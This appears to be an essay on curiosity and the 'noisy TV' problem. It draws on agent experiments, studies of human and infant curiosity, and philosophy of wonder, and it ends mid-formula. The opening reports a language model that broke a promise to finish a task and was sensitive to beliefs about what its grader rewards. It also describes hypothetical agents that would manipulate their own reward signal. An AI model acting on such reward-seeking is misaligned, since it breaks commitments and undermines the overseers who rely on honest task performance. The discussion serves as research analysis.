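The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading either set of documents as it did in the 87% condition. A new belief about what the grader rewards nearly eliminated the behaviour, although the reward had never penalised it. The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to that belief than the early one, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made it attend more to reward. Training on the documents changed the model's weights, so the new belief isn't quite a fact held in working memory.

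These results count against the idea that training leaves behind only blind habits, at least in large language models. They don't refute Turner's prediction, because the model broke its promise in order to finish the task and didn't touch the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that pursues the grader's approval as a means to something else.

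### Do minds trained to predict want predictable surroundings?

A similar dispute concerns prediction. In a 2023 interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky made what he called a wild guess that a system trained very hard to predict people might come to like tiny imitations of people that are easier to predict. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied that language models predict text without having any desire to predict it. The human brain learns to predict what the eyes will see, but nobody chooses to sit in a dark room to make those predictions more accurate. Pope added that models don't simply pick the most predictable texts when told in a prompt that they can influence their own future training data.

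In the comments, one reader recalled a history class with so many conversations that they wished less was happening, and suggested that people want a mixture of predictability and surprise. Pope then conceded that the original argument had gone a little too far, because a person may come to dislike unpredictability itself if something bad often follows unpredictable surroundings. But Pope still thought few people care much about how well they predict what they see, and counted this as evidence that a system trained to predict won't come to value correct predictions. A reader answered that Yudkowsky's guess was about liking predictable things, which is different from valuing correct predictions.

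The television agent resembles the exception Pope conceded, but in the opposite direction. Its world model learns to predict but doesn't choose where to look, so learning to predict doesn't make the agent prefer predictable surroundings. The policy controls where the agent looks, and training rewards it for surprise, so the agent may come to prefer unpredictable surroundings.

### Surprise, static or the reward signal

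An agent that came to value surprise would keep watching the static after it learned that radio waves caused it, because it still couldn't predict the dots. If it had a perfect antenna reading, it would stop watching, even after training had ended, provided it could tell that nothing on the screen would surprise it. It might also keep the antenna unplugged to preserve the surprise, much as some people avoid reading about a film before they see it.

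An agent that came to value static itself would keep watching in both cases. It could even use its knowledge that a station's signal replaces the static, either by keeping the set tuned to an empty channel or by building a transmitter to drown the station out.

An agent that came to value the reward signal would want to know how the program calculates it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode. If the program rewards surprise, this agent too has a reason to avoid the antenna. If the program rewards learning, the agent will leave once it can learn nothing more from static. If the agent could raise its reward directly, it would have no use for the television. If the program stopped calculating reward after training, watching static would bring no reward, though the agent might not know that.

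All three agents behave alike as long as static is surprising and surprise is rewarded. To find out what an agent has learned to pursue, researchers have to separate things that always went together in training. Brown and Young (2026) did this with 108 agents in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, and most then learned to reach a second object. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

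Each agent's preference depended on which feature its network detected most easily. An agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses more than red objects, while one trained on a red diamond pursued red objects much more than diamonds. The reward had favoured neither colour nor shape. An agent trained on static could likewise pursue flicker, graininess or black-and-white pictures, depending on which its network detects most easily.

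Old preferences also survived new training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after three million steps of the second task. It met no blue diamonds during those steps, so it never learned that diamonds no longer brought a reward. Continued training somewhere else may therefore leave an agent's interest in static intact. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, but the pattern held on average across their two-stage agents.

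A designer can try to separate surprise from static during training, before the agent settles on the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for a high average reward with training for a small worst-case regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best reward it could have earned. The paper shows that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can still come close to the best average reward, but not to the smallest worst-case regret. For the television, a regret-based method should favour rooms where the screen repeats a recording of static and the surprises are elsewhere, because an agent that pursues flicker loses the most reward there. In the paper's grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

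## Do people and infants lose interest once they know the cause?

People often lose interest in something once they have an explanation for it, mainly when the explanation leaves nothing more to find out. When they can't tell whether there is more to find, they may keep looking for a long time, even at random things. None of the main experiments quite matches the thought experiment, in which the agent gets an explanation but still can't predict what it will see.

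### A noisy TV for people

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version of the noisy TV for people. Participants saw a picture above three grey disks, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. The task had 61 states, each shown as a picture. Three were goals, which paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants had to reach a goal five times, and each search counted as one episode.

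Six pictures formed a path to the goals. At each picture, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two traps, whose only exit was back to the start. At the fourth picture, a third disk led into a region of 50 more pictures that contained no goal. Inside the region, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path.

The path practically always led to the same goal. The chance of reaching either of the other two was about one in 100 million, but participants knew that all three existed. The researchers varied the value of the reachable goal. Of the 57 participants left after six were excluded, 21 had a goal worth 2 francs, 19 had one worth 3 and 17 had one worth 4. From the second episode on, the 2-franc group could hope for a better prize, while the 4-franc group had already found the best one.

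The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the largest share of its time in the random region. Its searches did not get shorter between the second episode and the fifth. The statistical test favoured "no change" over "some change" by a factor of 3.7, which is moderate evidence from 21 people. Some members of the 4-franc group kept visiting the region too, though they had no money to gain there.

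On average, the participants had learned part of the map. Afterwards, the researchers gave them a sheet of pictures and asked them to draw the connections. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect map, the three groups averaged between about 0.44 and 0.56. Thirty of the 57 drew the whole path correctly, from the traps to the last picture before the goals.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted several models to the participants' clicks. Those with an intrinsic reward differed only in whether they rewarded newness, surprise or information gain. The newness model fitted best, followed by the information-gain model. By the fifth episode, the newness model predicted more than 60% of clicks, compared with a third by chance. It has 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers present it more as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think.

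Their definition of novelty helps explain the steady interest. The reward is −log p̃, where p̃ is the share of a participant's views so far that were of the current picture. Unlike a bonus of 1/√N, this reward doesn't wear off in the random region. Even someone who never left the region would see each picture only about once in 50 views, and would get a reward of about log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits each time.

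### What the participants didn't know

The researchers didn't tell participants that the random region held no prize, only that they couldn't reveal whether the task was deterministic or stochastic. A participant who had found 2 francs, and knew that 3 and 4 francs were somewhere, had good reason to search a region of 50 pictures. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that this group had an economically rational reason to keep searching, but argue that the group explored the random region too much, because participants could in theory have worked out how the region was built.

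It isn't clear how many participants knew the cause. Only 28% drew the connection between the path and the one picture from the random region that appeared on the sheet. This may understate what people understood, since the sheet showed only one of the 50 pictures, and some participants may have forgotten it or thought it unimportant. Half of those who drew the connection had never made that jump, so they must have grasped something more general. But people could know that a disk leads into the region without knowing that the region is random and empty.

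The 4-franc group is a better test of curiosity, because its members had no financial reason to explore. But the researchers excluded four people, three of them from this group, for taking more than three times as many actions as their group's average. They treated the long searches as a sign of inattention. If some of these people were in fact fascinated, the exclusions removed the clearest cases of curiosity.

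Clicking through pictures is also more active than watching static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their task to switching channels and to endless scrolling on social media. Passive looking seems to fade sooner. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues write in *Curiosity-driven exploration* that people and animals automatically turn towards new or surprising things, but that this response weakens after a few exposures. A person might therefore look away from static long before learning what causes it.

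### Do people leave what they can't learn?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 adults a choice between four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a participant picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the food, by rules that differed in difficulty. In the fourth, the computer chose the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

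After 15 required guesses on each family, participants had 250 free choices. The researchers had asked 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them there would be a test at the end. The other 186 could do as they liked.

| Monster family | Share of choices, asked to learn | Share of choices, free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides the food | 20.6% | 33.0% |
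| Two features vary, one decides | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features vary, both decide | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were asked to learn about all four families spent the most time on the random one, where there was nothing to learn. The instructions may have encouraged this by suggesting that there was something to learn in every family. The people who were free to choose neither preferred nor clearly avoided the random family.

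Ten and colleagues tested what guided the choices by comparing models based on a participant's recent success with a family and on learning progress, measured as the change in success over the last 15 guesses. A model that used both measures fitted best for 71% of those asked to learn and 74% of the rest. Some participants mainly sought families where their success was low, and others mainly sought families where it was changing. The progress-seekers chose the random family less often, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who sought low success. The researchers grouped participants using the same choices that the groups are meant to explain, so the comparison can't prove that attention to progress caused the better results.

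Progress is also hard to judge from 15 guesses. Someone guessing at random is right half the time on average, but their success rate will typically differ by 20 percentage points or so between the first seven guesses and the next eight through luck alone. A person could easily mistake a lucky run for the first sign of a rule. This may be one reason people are slower to abandon a random task than a well-designed program would be.

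Two papers support the idea that people care about learning progress, but not only that. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. Their choice of where to go next depended on both how much progress they expected and how new the place looked. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites research by Liquin and Lombrozo, who found that curiosity may depend partly on a person's judgement that more exploration will lead to learning. If so, an explanation could reduce curiosity by answering the question or by convincing the person that there is nothing more to learn.

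### A hole in the wall

In all these studies, people had to work out for themselves what they were dealing with. In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) instead supplied the cause to 11-month-old infants and watched what happened next. Their work built on *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015), in which 110 infants saw objects that seemed to break the laws of physics. The infants explored these objects more than objects that behaved normally. They tended to bang an object that had apparently passed through a wall and to drop one that had apparently floated.

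Perez and Feigenson rolled a toy, either a truck or a ball, down a ramp and behind a screen. A red wall blocked its path, and the infants could see the top of the wall above the screen. When the experimenter lifted the screen, the toy was either in front of the wall, where it should have stopped, or beyond it. The experimenter then turned the wall round to show its front. In the first experiment the wall was solid, so how the toy could have passed through it remained unexplained. In the second and third, the wall had a hole large enough for the toy to fit through.

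Each infant then had 30 seconds with the toy from the event and a new toy. The researchers measured how long the infant handled each one while looking at it. The table gives the average time with the old toy minus the average time with the new one.

| What the infants saw | Infants | Preference for the old toy (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Toy in front of a solid wall | 22 | 0.1 |
| Toy beyond a solid wall | 24 | 3.8 |
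| Toy beyond a wall with a hole | 20 | −1.6 |
| The same, with new infants | 20 | −0.1 |

Infants found the old toy more attractive after seeing an odd event they couldn't explain. Those who also saw the hole that explained it treated the toy much like infants who had never seen anything odd.

The evidence is weaker than it appears, however. The difference between the solid wall and the hole was significant the first time (p = 0.02) but only marginal in the repeat (p = 0.05). The same 24 infants from the first experiment served as the comparison for both groups that saw the hole. If those 24 happened to like the old toy unusually well, that alone could have produced both results.

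Perez and Feigenson consider another explanation, that the oddly shaped wall may have distracted the infants and made them forget the surprising event. They doubt this because infants who looked longer at the hole later showed a stronger preference for the new toy, while time spent looking at a solid wall didn't predict preference. The link is modest, accounting for 13% of the variation among 40 infants. They suggest a better test, which is to turn the wall upside down so that the hole is at the top, where it looks just as odd but can't explain how a rolling toy got through. They predict that the infants would go on exploring.

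They also cite a result that points the other way. Wang and Goldman found in 2016 that 12-month-olds could use information that came before a surprising event, but apparently not information that came after it. An infant who gets the information first may never be surprised. The agent in the thought experiment gets it after the event, as Perez and Feigenson's infants did.

Researchers have long disputed how reliable infants' looking times are and what they mean, so Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) carried out a meta-analysis of 76 studies, with 1,899 infants, that compared looking at unexpected events with looking at visually new ones. Perez and Feigenson's main measure required the infant to touch the toy as well as look at it, which makes it somewhat easier to interpret as a choice.

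The hole explains how the toy got past the wall and also lets the infant predict that the next toy will get past too. The infants could have lost interest for either reason, but learning about radio waves gives an agent only an explanation of the static.

### Two levers and a duck

Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, came closer to separating the two. They showed 64 preschoolers, averaging four years and nine months old, a red box with two levers. Pressing the levers made a toy duck and a puppet made of drinking straws pop up from the middle of the box. For 16 of the children, the experimenter and the child always pressed their levers at the same moment, so nobody could tell which lever moved which figure. The other 48 also saw each lever pressed alone.

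The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box and left the child to play with either box for a minute. Children who had seen only the joint presses played longer with the old red box. Of the three groups that had seen the levers work separately, two preferred the new box and one split its time about equally. These three groups differed in how often the figures popped up, how many demonstrations the child saw and whether the child got to press a lever alone, so none of these details probably explains the result.

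All the children knew that levers made the figures move, because they had pressed one themselves and seen the duck and the puppet appear. They were still interested if they couldn't say what a single lever would do.

Each figure might respond to the left lever, the right lever, either one, or only both together. With two figures, that leaves 16 possibilities, or 4 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. A child learns 2 bits by pressing one lever alone and the remaining 2 by pressing the other alone. Of the 16 children with the unexplained box, 12 pressed each lever separately at some point. Children in the other groups had already seen each lever pressed alone, so they had nothing left to learn about the levers.

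Schulz and Bonawitz didn't test whether the children learned from their own presses. They also recruited most of the children at a science museum, where children may be more willing than usual to experiment. But Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) fits the same pattern. That study varied how much preschoolers could learn from a toy and whether they could separate its parts and try each one alone. Both affected how the children played. When the evidence was already clear, they played indiscriminately.

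The children had a way to remove their uncertainty, unlike someone watching static. The experiment suggests that knowing the kind of cause won't end curiosity while there is an obvious test to run. It doesn't show what happens when there is no such test. An agent that has just heard about radio waves resembles the children with the unexplained box if it has an antenna within reach, but not if it can only watch the screen.

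### When a lesson ends the search too early

A child can also stop exploring because a lesson seems complete. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, built a toy out of coloured pipes that did four things. One tube squeaked when pulled out, a hidden button turned on a light, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face reversed. They tested 85 preschoolers in four groups. In the first, an adult said she would show the child how the toy worked, and made it squeak. In the second, she did the same but then stopped, saying she had forgotten something. In the third, she pretended to discover the squeak by accident. In the fourth, she showed the child the toy without demonstrating anything. All the children then played with it for as long as they liked.

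| What the adult did | Playing time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Found it by accident | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Showed only the toy | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children in the first three groups had all learned the same fact about the squeak. What differed was what the adult's behaviour implied about the rest of the toy. A helpful teacher who knew about the light would probably have shown it. Suppose a child thinks there is an even chance that the toy does something else, and expects a teacher who knows of another function to show it nine times in ten. If the teacher shows only the squeak, the chance of another function falls to

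(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

If the adult seems to find the squeak by accident, her failure to show anything else is no evidence, and the chance stays at 50%. Bonawitz and colleagues based their predictions on this kind of reasoning.

In a second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, the adult taught some children about the squeak directly. Others overheard her teaching another child, overheard her teaching a parent, or watched her make the toy squeak for her own amusement. Children who were taught directly tried an average of 3.1 kinds of action, and those who overheard another child's lesson tried 3.9. The other two groups averaged more than five. The researchers suggest that children expect a lesson for another child to suit them too, but not a lesson for an adult. They acknowledge that the children may have paid less attention when the adult was teaching their own parent.

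Total playing time did not differ reliably between the groups in the second experiment. The lesson narrowed what the children did with the toy, but it may not have made them lose interest in the toy as a whole. In the first experiment, the taught children spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, the one part they already understood, compared with 38% for children who saw the squeak happen by accident. Children can evidently be happy to keep using something after they learn how it works.

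An agent that learns from a trusted teacher that radio waves cause static could make the same mistake as these children. It might assume the lesson is complete and never discover that heat in the television's circuits also contributes. If it had discovered the role of radio waves by accident, it would have had more reason to look for other causes.

### Explanation and pleasure

An explanation may also shorten the pleasure something gives, which is separate from curiosity about it. Wilson, Centerbar and colleagues (2005), in *The pleasures of uncertainty*, gave people pleasant experiences in three settings and varied how easy those experiences were to understand. In one, people unexpectedly received a dollar coin attached to a card. According to Dean (2008), in *How to Feel More Pleasure*, some cards added the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?" to otherwise identical text. The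 questions made the gift seem easier to understand.

In all three settings, people's good moods lasted longer when the event was harder to make sense of. Other people who were asked to predict their feelings overwhelmingly preferred the more certain conditions and tended to expect better moods in them. So people seem to want explanations even when those explanations make their pleasure fade sooner.

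In Wilson and Gilbert's general account, people attend to an event, react to it, explain it and then adapt to it. Once people have explained an event, they pay less attention to it and feel less strongly about it. The account also covers unpleasant events, where a quick explanation helps people recover.

The card is unusual because the added questions contained almost no information and didn't help anyone predict whether another coin would arrive. If just feeling that they had an explanation shortened people's good mood, then learning that radio waves cause static might make it less enjoyable for a human viewer, even though the dots would stay just as unpredictable. But mood is only indirect evidence about interest, because people don't always look longest at what delights them most.

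Later related studies have also found benefits of uncertainty, though none repeats the coin experiment. Lee and Qiu (2009), in *When Uncertainty Brings Pleasure*, found that people who had won a lucky draw could have stronger, longer-lasting good feelings if they didn't yet know which prize they had won. They point out that the people with the coin weren't expecting to learn more. Gregory and colleagues (2021) handed fliers to 201 passers-by on a busy street, and those whose flier made them feel uncertain were more likely to stop and smell a bouquet of roses. The uncertainty had nothing to do with the roses, so the effect can't have come from leaving the roses unexplained.

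### Cause or prediction?

The coin experiment, which found an effect on mood, comes closest to testing knowledge of the kind of cause by itself, because the explanation didn't help participants predict anything. The lever experiment shows that children who know the kind of cause will keep exploring if they can't yet predict what each lever does. In the hole-in-the-wall experiment, learning the cause also made the event predictable, and the squeaking-toy experiment mostly tested beliefs about what else there was to find. The experiments with random pictures and random monsters tested only prediction, since nobody told the participants what produced the pictures or monsters.

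A variation on Modirshanechi and colleagues' task could separate the effect of knowing the cause from the effect of being able to predict the next picture. Researchers would tell everyone that the region of 50 pictures holds no prize. They would tell one group that a computer picks each picture at random, with equal odds. They wouldn't tell another group this, but would show them a caption naming the next picture before each click. The results should differ depending on which of the three intrinsic rewards drives people.

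| If people seek | After the warning | With captions |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Interest continues | Interest fades |
| Newness | Interest continues | Interest continues |
| Information gain | Interest fades | Interest fades once the captions prove reliable |

The existing results favour newness, but the participants had neither the warning nor the captions, and most could still hope for a larger prize.

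## Is it a mistake to stay curious about what one already understands?

Continuing to ask a question one has already answered is usually a waste of time, though some philosophers defend doing so to make sure the answer is right. But knowing that radio waves cause static answers only one of the questions a viewer could ask about it, and a viewer may also keep watching for reasons unrelated to any question.

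### How wonder ends

Aristotle begins *Metaphysics* with the claim that everyone naturally desires to know. He writes that people begin to inquire because they wonder that things are as they are, and that inquiry should leave them in the opposite state. One of his examples is the diagonal of a square. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal. People who don't know the reason find this astonishing, but nothing would astonish a geometer more than a diagonal that could be measured this way.

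A short proof shows that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the diagonal and the side of a square. Suppose some unit fits p times into the diagonal and q times into the side, and choose the largest such unit, so that p and q have no common factor. Pythagoras's theorem gives p² = 2q², so p is even. Then p² is divisible by 4, so q² is even and q is even too. But p and q can't both be even if they have no common factor. Anyone who has followed this proof can stop trying smaller units.

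Learning about radio noise can reverse a viewer's expectations in a similar way. The viewer may at first find it strange that the dots never settle into a pattern, but after learning that random noise drives them, would be astonished if they did. On the eight-pixel television, the chance that the next three frames all match the current one is 1 in 256³, or about one in 17 million. Unlike the geometer, who has nothing left to find out about whether a smaller unit would work, the viewer still can't say what the next frame will be.

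Adam Smith gives a fuller account of how wonder ends in an essay on the history of astronomy, published in *Essays on Philosophical Subjects* (1795). He calls our response to the unexpected "surprise", to the new and strange "wonder", and to the great or beautiful "admiration". A friend who turns up unannounced surprises us without being new. A comet makes us wonder even when we expect it, although Smith adds that an accurate description of a monster will reduce our wonder when we see it. A perfect antenna reading would work like such a description, removing the surprise of each frame and some of the wonder.

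Wonder can also come from the order of events. When one thing regularly follows another, we come to imagine the second as soon as the first occurs. If something else follows, we feel a gap between the events. Smith's example is a person who sees a piece of iron move towards a magnet for the first time. Descartes had proposed that invisible particles stream around the magnet and push the iron. Everyone is familiar with pushing, so the idea bridges the gap. Once we clearly see the whole chain of events, wonder "vanishes altogether", as it does for someone who has seen the machinery behind the scenes at the opera.

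A viewer of static sees no connection between one frame and the next because one doesn't cause the other. The chain of causes runs from lightning, machinery and other sources, through the antenna and the circuits, to the screen. A viewer who learns this understands why the frames aren't connected. Smith also describes a person who watches a card game without knowing the rules and soon becomes confused. Learning the rules would end the confusion, even though the person still couldn't predict the next card. On this account, knowing the kind of cause can be enough to end wonder at static.

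The explanation doesn't have to be true. Descartes's particles don't exist, and Smith says he judges theories of nature by how well they soothe the imagination, whether or not they are correct. But the steps in the explanation do have to be familiar. Smith thinks most people ignored chemistry because they knew nothing of its principles. By the same reasoning, the explanation "radio waves" would do little to satisfy someone who had never heard of radio.

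Familiarity can end wonder even when nothing has been explained. Dyers and brewers see nothing odd in steps that puzzle a visitor to the workshop, and hardly anyone asks how bread turns into flesh and bone. Smith compares a philosopher to a musician whose trained ear catches a slight discord that others miss. Static might therefore bore a child who grew up with it but interest a physicist, who wants to know why the noise is random at all.

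### Asking again

Smith describes when wonder ends, and recent philosophers have argued about when it ought to. Jane Friedman has proposed an "ignorance norm", which says that you ought not to wonder or inquire whether something is true while knowing whether it is. Archer explains in *Wondering about What You Know* that Friedman's evidence includes how odd it sounds to say that you are wondering whether the bank is open but know that it is. On Friedman's view, wondering involves suspending judgement, which is a commitment to staying neutral, while knowing involves believing. Someone who does both is therefore neutral about a question and also committed to an answer.

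Dennis Whitcomb reaches a similar conclusion. He holds that only knowledge satisfies curiosity, which would explain why it sounds wrong to say that you know something but are curious whether it's so. An agent that knew radio waves caused the static but still wondered whether they did would be making a mistake on either view.

Friedman accepts that a person can know something and wonder about it at the same time. In one of her examples, a person spends 20 minutes wondering where her keys are, then remembers that she put them in her tennis bag. She learned nothing new in those 20 minutes, so she must have known all along. Archer replies that the person did nothing wrong, since wondering may be the best way to jog her memory. Friedman could say that the person wasn't really wondering, but if nobody can wonder about what they know, there is no need for a norm against it. She could also say that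 breaking the norm is sometimes harmless, but Archer thinks that would make the norm little more than a suggestion.

The keys are a good counterexample to a norm without exceptions, but they don't help an agent that can recall what causes static. Double-checking is more relevant. Woodard, in *The Ignorance Norm & Paradoxical Assertions*, describes a student who knows that beryllium is an alkaline earth metal but looks it up anyway in an open-book exam, and a laboratory that has sequenced the virus behind COVID-19 and asks another to confirm the result. Most philosophers allow that people can know things without being completely certain of them. If so, someone who knows something can still become more confident of it, guard against a particular kind of error, or learn why it is true. The mathematician Michael Atiyah once reported that he had proved a theorem and was still trying to understand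 why it held.

Woodard also suggests that the odd sentences sound wrong because asserting something means proposing that everyone in the conversation treat it as settled, and a speaker who questions it in the same sentence undoes that proposal. The fault would then be conversational and have no bearing on what people may wonder in private. It also sounds natural to say that you know you bought all the ingredients but are double-checking, just to be sure.

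Double-checking seems worthwhile, but it gives an agent only a weak reason to keep investigating the cause of static. An agent that is already nearly sure has little to gain from one more test, and each successful test makes the next one less useful. A few checks would be sensible, but after that almost any unfamiliar object would teach the agent more.

### Which question has the agent answered?

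A defender of the ignorance norm could say that people who double-check are asking a new question. Woodard answers that the defender must then identify a new question whose answer those people don't already know. If the laboratory's staff know the sequence and know what they reported, they already know that the report was right, so that can't be the new question.

Knowing what causes static doesn't tell an agent what the next frame will be. An agent that knows about radio waves can therefore wonder about the next frame without breaking the ignorance norm, because it doesn't yet know what that frame will be.

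The norm rules out some questions but doesn't give anyone a reason to ask the rest. At 30 frames a second, a viewer watching static could ask 108,000 times an hour what the next frame will be. Each answer comes a thirtieth of a second later and doesn't help predict the next one. A viewer who had bet on a pixel would have a reason to care, and so would one testing an antenna, because the frame would then be evidence about something else. Without such a reason, wondering about the next frame is a poor use of attention, even though the question is open.

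A better open question about static is which appliance in the house is making it worse, because the answer would still be useful tomorrow.

### Curiosity as a drive towards knowledge

In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) tries to explain which open questions attract curious creatures. Animals learn by correcting their predictions, so they tend to gain knowledge when something surprises them. On this account, curiosity is an appetite for surprise, but its purpose is to gain knowledge. Nagel compares it to thirst. Brain cells detect the concentration of ions, but the purpose of thirst is to keep the whole body supplied with water. An animal doesn't need a concept of knowledge to be curious, any more than it needs a concept of fluid balance to be thirsty.

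Nagel introduces the account with Schmidhuber's example of a screen of white noise. She takes its dullness as evidence that curiosity is not a drive for raw information. She describes static as rich in information but unsurprising, because viewers have no particular expectations about how the dots will fall.

This is a different sense of "surprise" from the one measured in bits. If the pixels on the eight-pixel television are random, an all-white frame scores the same 8 bits as any other. But suppose the viewer had thought there was a 1% chance that the screen was stuck on white. After one white frame, that chance rises to

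0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/256) ≈ 72%.

The viewer would take notice, because this frame suggests that something about the television has changed. Surprise in Nagel's sense is closer to what this viewer feels, and is a better sign that there is something to learn.

But watching static does produce knowledge. A viewer who sees that the third dot is white knows that it is white, and the next frame brings eight more facts of the same kind. If curiosity aims at knowledge of any sort, static should satisfy it for ever. Nagel's account therefore works only if curiosity favours knowledge that lasts or applies to other cases. She suggests something like this when she compares tossing a coin with an experiment by Hsee and Ruan.

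In that experiment, people waited in a room with 30 trick pens. They were told that pens with a red sticker had a live battery and always gave a painful shock, pens with a green sticker had a dead battery and never did, and pens with a yellow sticker could have either. In four minutes, participants clicked yellow pens 4.16 times on average, compared with 1.69 times for green and 1.03 for red. They already knew that live batteries caused the shocks, but they still wanted to know which yellow pens had one. Once they had clicked a yellow pen, though, they knew whether it would shock them if they clicked it again. Nagel points out that a coin toss has no such consequences for the future, and neither does a frame of static.

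An animal that kept watching static for surprise alone would be like one that kept drinking because a disease had upset its sense of thirst. In both cases, the signal would continue without the benefit it evolved to bring. Nagel suggests that animals seldom do this because they have few easy ways to produce random events, but concedes that people do sometimes get stuck flipping channels. An artificial agent's reward did not evolve, so its only purpose is the one its designers had. If they reward surprise in bits, they have made the mistake, because an agent that watches static is doing what the reward favours.

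Nagel also disagrees with the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who has written that curiosity ends when an animal forms a belief that answers its question. Nagel objects that false beliefs and lucky guesses answer questions too, so this kind of curiosity would make animals more decisive without making them better informed. That is a fair objection to Carruthers's view of what curiosity is for, but his view has some merit as a description of people, who often stop asking once they have something that sounds like an answer.

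### Answers that explain nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *"Science" as Curiosity-Stopper* (2007) is about answers that satisfy curiosity without explaining what was asked about. Yudkowsky imagines reading on a train by a brilliant light he makes by magic. To avoid attracting attention, he says "Science!" to anyone who asks how it works, and they turn away satisfied. They still don't know whether the light will brighten or fade, or how to make one themselves. "Electricity!" often ends questions about an ordinary light bulb in the same way.

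Yudkowsky argues that people lose interest in something because they think somebody else understands it. But another person's knowledge doesn't reduce their own ignorance, so it shouldn't reduce their curiosity. If it did, they could ignore a green elephant floating in the living room as soon as a voice told them that science could explain it.

"Radio waves" could easily be a label of this kind. It gives the viewer no way to predict the next frame or to produce one. Someone who knows a little about radio could use it to work out that unplugging the antenna may weaken the static and that a strong enough station will replace it. But a viewer who can only repeat the phrase has learned almost nothing about static, and has probably lost interest too early.

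Some readers of the essay defended stopping early. One pointed out that nobody can learn everything, so people need rules for when to stop, and that stopping an inquiry matters more than losing curiosity because people inquire into things they need to know. Another said that if somebody understands light bulbs, the bulbs probably hold no unforeseen dangers, and somebody can replace one that breaks. These are good reasons to spend time on other things, but they don't address Yudkowsky's main point, because they don't show that the person who stops has understood anything.

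*[SEQ RERUN] "Science" as Curiosity-Stopper*, a summary of the essay for a later discussion, recommends being satisfied only with a predictive model. No ordinary viewer of static could predict every dot, so a more reasonable test is whether the model predicts everything that can be predicted with the available instruments. For the eight-pixel television without an antenna, a model passes if it gives each of the 256 frames an equal chance. Having heard of radio is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to have that model.

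Labels of this kind are mainly a danger to people, who might lose interest too soon. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors is likely to keep paying attention for too long.

### Enjoying what one understands

Even a complete explanation need not make something dull. In *Joy in the Merely Real* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses lines from John Keats's poem *Lamia*, which lament that science has moved the rainbow into "the dull catalogue of common things". Yudkowsky answers that mystery is a fact about the observer's mind and not about the rainbow. Everything real is liable to end up in that catalogue sooner or later, so a person who can enjoy only the unexplained will eventually be disappointed in everything. (A reader commenting on another of his posts, *Fake Reductionism*, suspected that Keats was playing with this idea for poetic effect and didn't hold it himself.)

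This is a good argument that people had better learn to enjoy things they can explain. But the experiment with the dollar coins suggests that explanations can shorten enjoyment, and the argument doesn't show otherwise. Smith's view allows for both. We can admire a mountain we have seen many times, with no surprise and nothing new to discover. But he also observes that great and beautiful things affect us less when we see them every day, because surprise and wonder no longer support our admiration.

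Curiosity and appreciation are different reasons to keep watching. A curious viewer wants to find something out, and loses interest in a recording of static once there is nothing more to learn from it. Someone who likes the look of static could play the same recording every evening. Aristotle noticed this kind of pleasure when he wrote that people love their senses, and sight above all, even when they have no use for what they see.

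An explanation can also add to appreciation. A person who learns that some of the static comes from the early universe may like it more, without wanting to know anything else about the dots. An agent rewarded only for novelty gets no reward for this appreciation.

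## How fast should curiosity in a model fall?

An agent's interest in one thing should fall about as fast as it learns what is useful about that thing, and should rise again when that knowledge may be out of date. How strong its curiosity should be overall is a separate question. An agent can lose interest in static alone, or in everything at once if its designers reduce the intrinsic reward. Recent experiments with language models suggest that reducing this reward during training helps, but their results conflict on whether to do it gradually.

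### Interest in one thing

Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, work out how curious an agent ought to be from what curiosity is for. Suppose an agent will meet some of the things around it again, and will earn a reward whenever it responds to one correctly. It doesn't have time to learn about all of them. For each thing, let p be the probability that it comes up again, and let c be the agent's confidence, meaning the probability that it already knows the right response. The value of everything the agent knows is then

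V = Σ p c.

Confidence grows with exposure, h, which is the number of times the agent has met the thing:

c = 1 − e^(−γh),

where γ is how quickly the agent can learn about it. One more exposure raises V by about

p × γ × e^(−γh),

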